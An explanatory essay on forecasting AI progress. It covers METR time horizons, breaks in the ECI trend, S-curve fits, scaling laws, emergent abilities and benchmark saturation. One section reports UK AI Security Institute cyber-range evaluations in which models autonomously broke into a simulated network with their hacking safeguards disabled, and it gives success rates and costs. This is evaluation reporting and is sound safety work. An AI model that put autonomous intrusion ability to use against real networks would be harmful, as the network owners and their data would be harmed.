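The ECI trend follows whichever developer is ahead, so it can hide what happened at each company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with entries from 2026. The industry-wide slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but only because OpenAI's scores began rising faster and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's slope showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

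METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic, which it estimated at 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). nostalgebraist points out that the two breaks together don't mean AI is now progressing four times as fast as in early 2024, because each company sped up only once, and suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one OpenAI had already had, arriving later. If that is right, the 2025 break is weak evidence that a third will come.

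### Why METR's doubling time kept falling

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months. METR's January 2026 revision reduced that to 4.3 months (131 days). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. At face value, the pace nearly doubled in twenty months.

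But METR had changed both the tasks and the period to which it fit the line. Readers can separate the effects of these two changes because METR's January revision gives doubling times, in days, for several periods on both the old and new tasks.

| Models included | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

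Within each row, the tasks change but the period stays the same. The new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth for models from 2023 onward, and by nearly as much for models from 2024 onward. The doubling time in the top row barely changes, partly because METR reused its oldest models' old scores instead of retesting them.

Within each column, only the period changes. On the old tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. If AI had improved at a steady rate, the starting year would have made little difference, apart from chance. The choice of period therefore accounts for more of the fall than the choice of tasks, because AI really did speed up.

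Chance still seriously affects trends measured over short periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Five months later, METR's fit for 2024 and 2025 combined gave 109 days on the same old tasks, lower than either of his estimates. The difference must come from which models were included and how the line was fitted. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a possible speed-up in their original work, but they had only about six models from 2024 onward to support it.

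Measuring tasks by how long they take humans may have exaggerated the break. In Fithian's estimates, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so a model that starts to improve within that range can move through it quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of 57 minutes. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months between those releases, during the period when progress seemed to speed up.

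Comparing growth before and after the easy stretch gives a rough check. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the first GPT-4 in 2023, the horizon rose from two seconds to about three and a half minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it rose from 57 minutes to 320, doubling about every three and a half months. Progress was about twice as fast after the easy stretch as before, so the scale alone cannot explain the break. The ECI also sped up, and it does not use human working times.

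ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found doubling times robust to errors in the human times, but it did not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which ErnestScribbler notes could change the doubling time. Correcting this bias would lengthen the longest horizons most and make recent progress look even faster.

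The November figure is harder to interpret. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had reported in January for models from 2023 and from 2024, so it isn't clear evidence that AI progress sped up again during 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR had also changed its tasks again, adding some that would take people far longer and some that were more open-ended.

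### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use METR's data to reach a very different conclusion. They fit a logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it starts to flatten, is June 6, 2025. By this reading, growth had begun to slow eight months before the paper appeared.

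A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the fitted curve must level off near 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here B is the ability of the base model, which has been trained on a vast amount of text but not trained to reason. R is the quality of a model's reasoning, and is zero for models without reasoning training. B and R each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. Because the two abilities multiply, rapid gains in one can make up for slowing gains in the other.

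In the fitted model, base ability passes its inflection point on November 21, 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out. Growth in reasoning then raises the total until reasoning passes its own inflection point on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens.

A theorem in the paper generalizes the idea to several technologies whose S-curves multiply together and have evenly spaced inflection points. With three technologies, the slope on a logarithmic chart starts at about 3, in suitable units, then drops to 2 when one technology matures, then to 1, then to 0. Growth continues as long as one of the technologies is still improving, and after that only a new one can sustain it.

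This simplified product can slow down but never speed up on a logarithmic chart, because the logarithm of a logistic curve bends downward everywhere. It therefore could not have produced the break that Epoch AI found. The fitted model could have, because it includes reasoning only from the first reasoning models onward.

The single S-curve fits METR's horizons closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts about 27 million times as much as a 20% error on GPT-2's two seconds. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where the two errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair,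 and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

METR says it has seen no slowdown, and the mathematics supports its other objection to S-curve forecasts, that early data cannot reveal the ceiling. A logistic curve has the formula:

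y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and k sets the speed of growth. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters:

y ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀)) = (L × e^(−kt₀)) × e^(kt)

The early part of a logistic curve is approximately exponential. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate k and the product L·e^(−k·t₀), but not the ceiling L and the inflection point t₀ separately. If a forecaster makes the ceiling ten times as high and moves the inflection point later by ln(10)/k, the early part of the curve stays almost the same.

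The table shows a time horizon, in hours, that starts at about one hour and initially doubles every four months, with four different ceilings.

| Months from start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 487 | 339 | 84 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 | 98 |

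After a year, even the lowest ceiling has reduced the horizon by only 7%. A logistic curve always falls below the matching exponential by exactly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so it is 7% below at 7% of its ceiling and 50% below at half.

METR's measurements are much too noisy to detect a shortfall of 7%. Its January revision gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 173 minutes, with a 95% interval from 81 to 411. Combining results from many models reduces the noise somewhat, but the models took largely the same tasks, so their results share some errors.

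Uncertainty about the ceiling has a fairly small effect on the date of the inflection point. In the table, that point comes after about 27 months with a ceiling of 100 hours, 40 months with 1,000 and 53 months with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays it by only 13 months, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten so quickly. Someone with outside reasons to expect a ceiling, such as a limit on the supply of chips, could therefore make a useful guess at the date while knowing the ceiling only roughly.

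METR's argument is weaker if the ceiling is already close. Ge and colleagues think AI has passed the inflection point, and if it had, the data would contain a good deal of information about the ceiling. Researchers can also test such a forecast against new models within months.

### Measurements since the forecast

The single S-curve had a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but by the time the paper appeared on February 9, 2026, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so a plateau near 200 was still possible.

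Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had switched to its new tasks, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes (5.2 hours), just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

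The results on individual tasks support the same conclusion without relying on a fitted curve. The collection included 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, which would be surprising if horizons were leveling off at three to five hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it was supposed to stay close to METR's exponential until July, but its forecast was already too low in February. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.7 hours by early February, while the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The old tasks were nearly saturated, so they could not have shown whether the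 predicted plateau arrived on time.

METR's November update included longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But it came only four and a half months after the predicted plateau. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, continued exponential growth would have put results only about 2.4 times above a flat trend by then, which is about as large as the upward uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single AI model. The November results are evidence against a plateau in July, but they don't rule out a slowdown that began in the autumn.

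Ge and colleagues forecast a plateau only if no breakthrough as important as reasoning comes along, so defenders of the two-part model could attribute any continued growth to such a breakthrough. Unless they specify beforehand what would count as one, the forecast is very difficult to refute.

### Did base models really reach a plateau?

The two-part model also includes a claim about base models, and data on those have since become available. Developers measure a base model by its pretraining loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code.

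In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two connected lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis.

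The slow stretch before 2026 looks like the plateau that Ge and colleagues inferred. But it ended, and the commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that it was never a limit of the technology. By gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures fit this account fairly well. Techkoll reports that the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, and that Anthropic's later speed-up is less clear. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

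The capability trends did not change when OpenAI's loss did. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, which also combines many tests, shows a break in early 2026. The reverse happened when reasoning models arrived. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores considerably while leaving pretraining loss almost unchanged. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is the later stage of training.

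METR researchers have suggested an explanation for the mismatch in 2026, though only as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem, and improving that skill can raise test scores even when the base model barely changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from this skill and its recent gains mostly from better base models, the scores could have risen steadily while the source of progress changed. The hypothesis would mean that a smooth capability trend can hide a large change in what drives it.

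### How little the past break says about the next one

The evidence of a break in 2024 is fairly strong for coding and mathematics. The time horizon and the ECI measure difficulty in unrelated ways, and both began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The evidence is much thinner for work that a computer cannot easily check.

A forecaster cannot tell from one break how often to expect them. If breaks come at random, at a constant average rate, and the four years of ECI data in Epoch AI's study contain exactly one, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one break in about 160 years to about 1.4 breaks a year. Counting Anthropic's later speed-up as a second break only narrows the range to between one in 17 years and 1.8 a year.

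The trend provided no reason to expect a change in autumn 2024 either. In nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI, the slope was roughly constant until reasoning models arrived and roughly constant again afterward. Someone following OpenAI's research on reasoning might have expected the change. Ge and colleagues similarly conclude that predicting whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the technology and can't be done by fitting a curve to past scores.

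## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models improve?

Pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so developers can predict it before they train a larger model. Researchers disagree about whether particular abilities, such as arithmetic or hacking, improve as smoothly. If these abilities don't, a model could gain a dangerous one with little warning even while every broad trend holds.

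### Scaling laws

Researchers call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell predictably as they increased the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. A basic scaling law has this form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

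L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The excess loss, L − L∞, falls in a straight line when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic.

In many experiments α is small, so lowering the excess loss takes large increases in compute. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the excess loss by only 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much.

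Nobody has fully explained why loss follows this formula, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The slope also differs between experiments, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem. Extrapolating a scaling law has already misled developers. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022, another group found that the two should grow at the same rate and that earlier developers had trained models on too little text.

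A forecaster needs more than a scaling law to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. The law relates loss to compute, so predicting a date also requires a forecast of compute. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, very little of which involves, say, adding four-digit numbers, so a model could learn to add them with hardly any visible change in its loss.

### The claim that abilities emerge

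*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, the accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The accuracy of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly, but only at about five times that much compute.

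The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another example of how misleading a flat series can be. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

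The thresholds aren't fixed, either. One team found that training models to follow written instructions helped only very large models, but another team soon got it to work in smaller ones. Wei and colleagues expected better data and methods to lower other thresholds too.

An ability that rises sharply on these charts can still develop slowly over time, because the compute axis is logarithmic. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, an ability that emerged over a tenfold increase in compute would take about 20 months to emerge.

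### The reply that scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs n correct tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about pⁿ. As p rises gradually, pⁿ can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens, n × (1 − p), falls gradually.

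"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It rescored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden rise became gradual. It also used more questions, because a model that answers one in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

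The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. Many of the claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and over 92% of those appeared under two of its 39 scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the answer matches the expected text exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Under the second rule, a model that assigns 34% probability to the correct option and 35% to a wrong one scores zero, but raising the correct option's probability by two points would earn it full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models by using similarly strict scoring.

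Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six of their tests, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was near chance, so the two groups agree about much of the evidence. But Wei and colleagues called strict scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where a model only has to choose among given options. They added that the gradual improvement in loss did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

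Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. The evidence does not support the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which Stanford HAI, a research institute at the university where Schaeffer and colleagues worked, used in its article on the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues found a smooth measure after the jump had happened, whereas a forecaster has to choose the right measure beforehand and know how it converts into success at the task.

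### A task with 50 steps

Many useful jobs resemble a long answer in which every token must be right. If a 50-step task fails when any step goes wrong, and an AI completes each step independently with probability r, it completes the whole task with probability r⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average number of failed steps in 50 | Chance of completing all 50 | Length of task completed half the time |
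|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 693 steps |

Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, and an AI's reliability on each step improves from 90% to 99%. An examiner who gives credit for each correct step would see that same rise, while one who counts only completed tasks would see the success rate go from about one in 200 to about three in five. At 90% reliability, the AI would probably fail all of its first 20 attempts, so the second examiner couldn't tell it apart from an AI that can't do the task at all.

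In the last column, the length of task that the AI completes half the time roughly doubles whenever its error rate halves. If the error rate halved every year, this length would follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, even as the success rate on the 50-step task rose sharply within a few years. The time horizon can therefore grow smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves suddenly.

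Real steps are not independent. An AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. But one step may be far harder than the rest. If the AI can't do that step at all, we can't use its improvement on the other 49 to predict when it will complete the task.

### Curves that allow for bends

A forecaster might hope to catch such changes by fitting a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several ordinary scaling laws with smooth bends. With a single bend, the formula is:

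y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the model's error and x is whatever the developer is increasing, such as training data or compute. The constant a is the error floor, b sets the curve's overall height, and c₀ is its initial slope. The curve bends at x = d, where the slope changes by c₁, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper.

When x is far below d, the expression in the large brackets is almost exactly 1, which leaves an ordinary scaling law with slope c₀. When x is far above d, the expression is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. Each additional bend adds another factor of the same kind, so the curve can describe a model that gets worse for a while before it improves.

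This formula also shows why data from before a sharp bend can't reveal it in practice. With c₁ = 1 and f = 0.1, the extra factor lowers the error above the floor by only 0.01% at half the scale of the bend, but by 50% at twice that scale. With perfect measurements, one could in principle detect the 0.01% reduction and infer the bend, but ordinary variation between training runs would hide a reduction that small.

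Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained models on different numbers of examples of four-digit addition and found a sharp bend at about 415 examples. Their curve accurately predicted the results of larger training sets only if they fitted it to data that included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend.

The method has extrapolated well when the data already cover the area around a bend. It gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of a set of image-classification tasks and 75% of a set of language tasks, while the best of four simpler formulas did so on 14% and 10%. These results are more informative than a close fit, because a curve with enough bends can fit almost any smooth series. Even so, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls such extrapolations inherently uncertain and criticizes methods that produce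 a single best curve. The same limit applies to trends over time, such as the one that bent without warning in 2024.

### How often task scores are predictable

Downstream tasks are the tests and jobs on which researchers try out a trained model, as opposed to predicting text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores on such tasks follow a simple curve. They plotted scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study against pretraining loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

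Small changes in method could alter the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in one set because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared when the models covered a wider range of losses.

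Some of the 28 failures may therefore reflect poor experiments more than real irregularity. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their finding describes current practice and that better techniques might improve on it. They also point to later research in which some leaps remained when scored in other ways, so not all of the irregularity comes from strict scoring.

Lourie returned to the problem with a partly different team in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256. Developers had missed such laws in small models largely because they had not searched hard enough for good settings.

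This is a better defense of the scaling law for loss than of predictions about abilities. The 2026 paper relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, but it says those abilities can be hard to predict. It also warns that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate loss to much larger models.

Other work from 2026 is somewhat more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions for downstream tasks as noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss, but cites a 2025 study in which accuracy often followed a simple formula under controlled conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the past scores of many models. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56%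 for a standard S-shaped formula. An average error that low would be excellent for most purposes, but it could still hide a large error on a single task where performance jumped suddenly.

The unpredictability of single tasks matters less for forecasting AI as a whole than one might conclude from the 39% figure. If a hundred tasks each improve suddenly but at different times, their average rises fairly steadily. An index such as the ECI can therefore follow a steady trend even when most of its components don't. Forecasting is most difficult when it concerns one particular ability.

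### When only complete success counts

A sudden jump that appears only because the scoring gives no credit for partial success can still reflect a sudden change in real consequences, because partial success at some tasks doesn't achieve the goal. A proof with one false step in 50 doesn't prove the theorem, and an intruder stopped at the last barrier doesn't get the data.

Hacking provides a recent example. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI must break into without human help. The institute built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the AI to find, but not into Zero Energy, its hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

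*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once models could succeed, the typical time and cost of a successful run fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

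Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favored the models in several ways. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in, and they had no internet access.

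The gap between the models may also overstate the speed of progress. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so some of the gap may come from comparing a cheaper model with a more expensive one.

Even with strict scoring, the result implies a large underlying gain. A model with a true success rate below 76% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11. If GPT-6 Astra's true rate was 76%, GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5%, and the attack was a chain of at least ten independent steps, the error rate per step must have fallen roughly tenfold. Alternatively, the newer models may have been able to do something essential that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. There is some support for this, because the institute saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own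 tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Scores on shorter tasks gave only a partial warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each test a single skill. Success in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. At 85% per task, a chain of ten tasks would succeed only about a fifth of the time, so a moderate gain on single tasks could produce a dramatic gain on the whole chain. But success at evasion barely rose, from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so a forecaster should not assume that success there would carry over to a network that has one.

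On the institute's easier range, *The Last Ones*, the success rate had risen more gradually. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the success rate, though ten attempts per version are too few to measure either rate well.

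### Open problems in mathematics

Each unsolved problem in mathematics has its own difficulty, so the field has thousands of thresholds instead of one. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). There were about 9% as many groups as problems, which suggests that most of the problems were still too hard.

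If problems differ widely in difficulty, the number solved should grow gradually as models improve, even though each problem goes abruptly from unsolved to solved. Some of the suddenness in October came from OpenAI publishing so many results at once. Partial credit is more available in mathematics than on a cyber range. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them.

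The consequences were still abrupt, because a model that can solve one such problem can immediately try thousands. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. A human mathematician who learned a powerful new method would need years to apply it so widely.

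### What does a given height on the line mean?

These cases lead to an objection that applies even if a trend never breaks. It appears in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But people usually want to know what an AI will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height, and the line doesn't show that.

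The essay's example is perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with pretraining loss. Someone might correctly predict the perplexity of a model two years from now, but nobody could have worked out in advance what perplexity a model needs to play chess at a given level. Developers had to train the models and see. The essay argues that, in the same way, nobody knows where on a graph of perplexity an AI becomes able to kill everyone.

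The objection is strong against loss and perplexity, and the 2026 findings on small models support it. It is weaker against the time horizon, which gives at least a rough idea of which jobs AI becomes able to do. Researchers can also learn from thresholds that models have already crossed, by checking how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on shorter hacking tasks before one failed on Zero Energy and the other succeeded. They can't make this comparison for an ability that no AI has had yet. The people who designed Zero Energy also misjudged how long the test would last, which is a reason to be cautious about expert judgment.

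Fast growth limits how much a forecast date changes if the time horizon that an ability requires is uncertain, just as it does for an uncertain S-curve ceiling. At a four-month doubling time, even a hundredfold uncertainty about the required time horizon amounts to only about 27 months. But this holds only if the ability depends on what the time horizon measures. If it depends on something else, as the ability to evade a security team does, it might arrive well before or after those dates.

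## Can the way AI is measured create or hide a break?

Every break in AI progress described so far is a break in a series of test results. A change in the tests, or in the statistics used to turn results into a score, can therefore look like a change in AI or hide one.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

In 2026 the leading models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours), but only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long.

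Tasks that a model fails about half the time are the most useful for estimating its 50% horizon, while tasks it almost always completes provide little information. Suppose METR used only its five longest tasks. If a model solved three of them instead of two, its success rate would rise from 40% to 60%, and with β = 1 in METR's formula its horizon would become 2.25 times as long. At a four-month doubling time, that increase equals nearly five months of progress. METR fits all 228 tasks together, which reduces the influence of any single result, but estimates at the upper end of the scale still depend on very few of them.

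METR had tried to prevent this in January by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but by May it had to warn about horizons above 16 hours. Cotra adds that human completion times are estimated instead of measured more often for the longest tasks than for shorter ones.

The Mythos Preview interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. At the lower end, the model's estimate would be below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and at the upper end it would be far ahead of the trend. Comparing two models is somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because both attempted the same tasks. But if both solve nearly everything, the test can't show how far apart they are, and a level jump of several months could go unnoticed.

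Saturation also makes the results more sensitive to statistical choices. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the mistake had made the trend slightly too steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which over two years of growth would lengthen a doubling time of 4 months to about 4.2.

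### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but these are slow to make. Timing people on METR's earlier tasks took several researcher-years. Models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI, while its designers were still working on it.

METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, or about 40 hours. This figure and the May estimate of 16 hours or more come from different tasks, so a growth rate calculated from them could partly reflect the change in tasks. METR's January revision had already changed some models' horizons by more than half, though the models themselves were the same. A growth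 rate is more reliable when METR runs the older models on the new tasks too.

The update also included more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR averaged such tasks into its main series, the line would drop, which could look like a slowdown. If it left them out, the line would keep rising but would describe only work that a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

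### Equal steps that are not equal gains

A time horizon also depends on how human working time relates to difficulty for AI. METR's original formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is METR's success curve in logarithmic form, with α reflecting the AI's ability. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall:

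log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

All the AI models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. The fuller version uses item-response theory, the family of methods behind the ECI, to give each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people equally long need not be equally hard for AI.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This flat stretch may have exaggerated the 2024 break.

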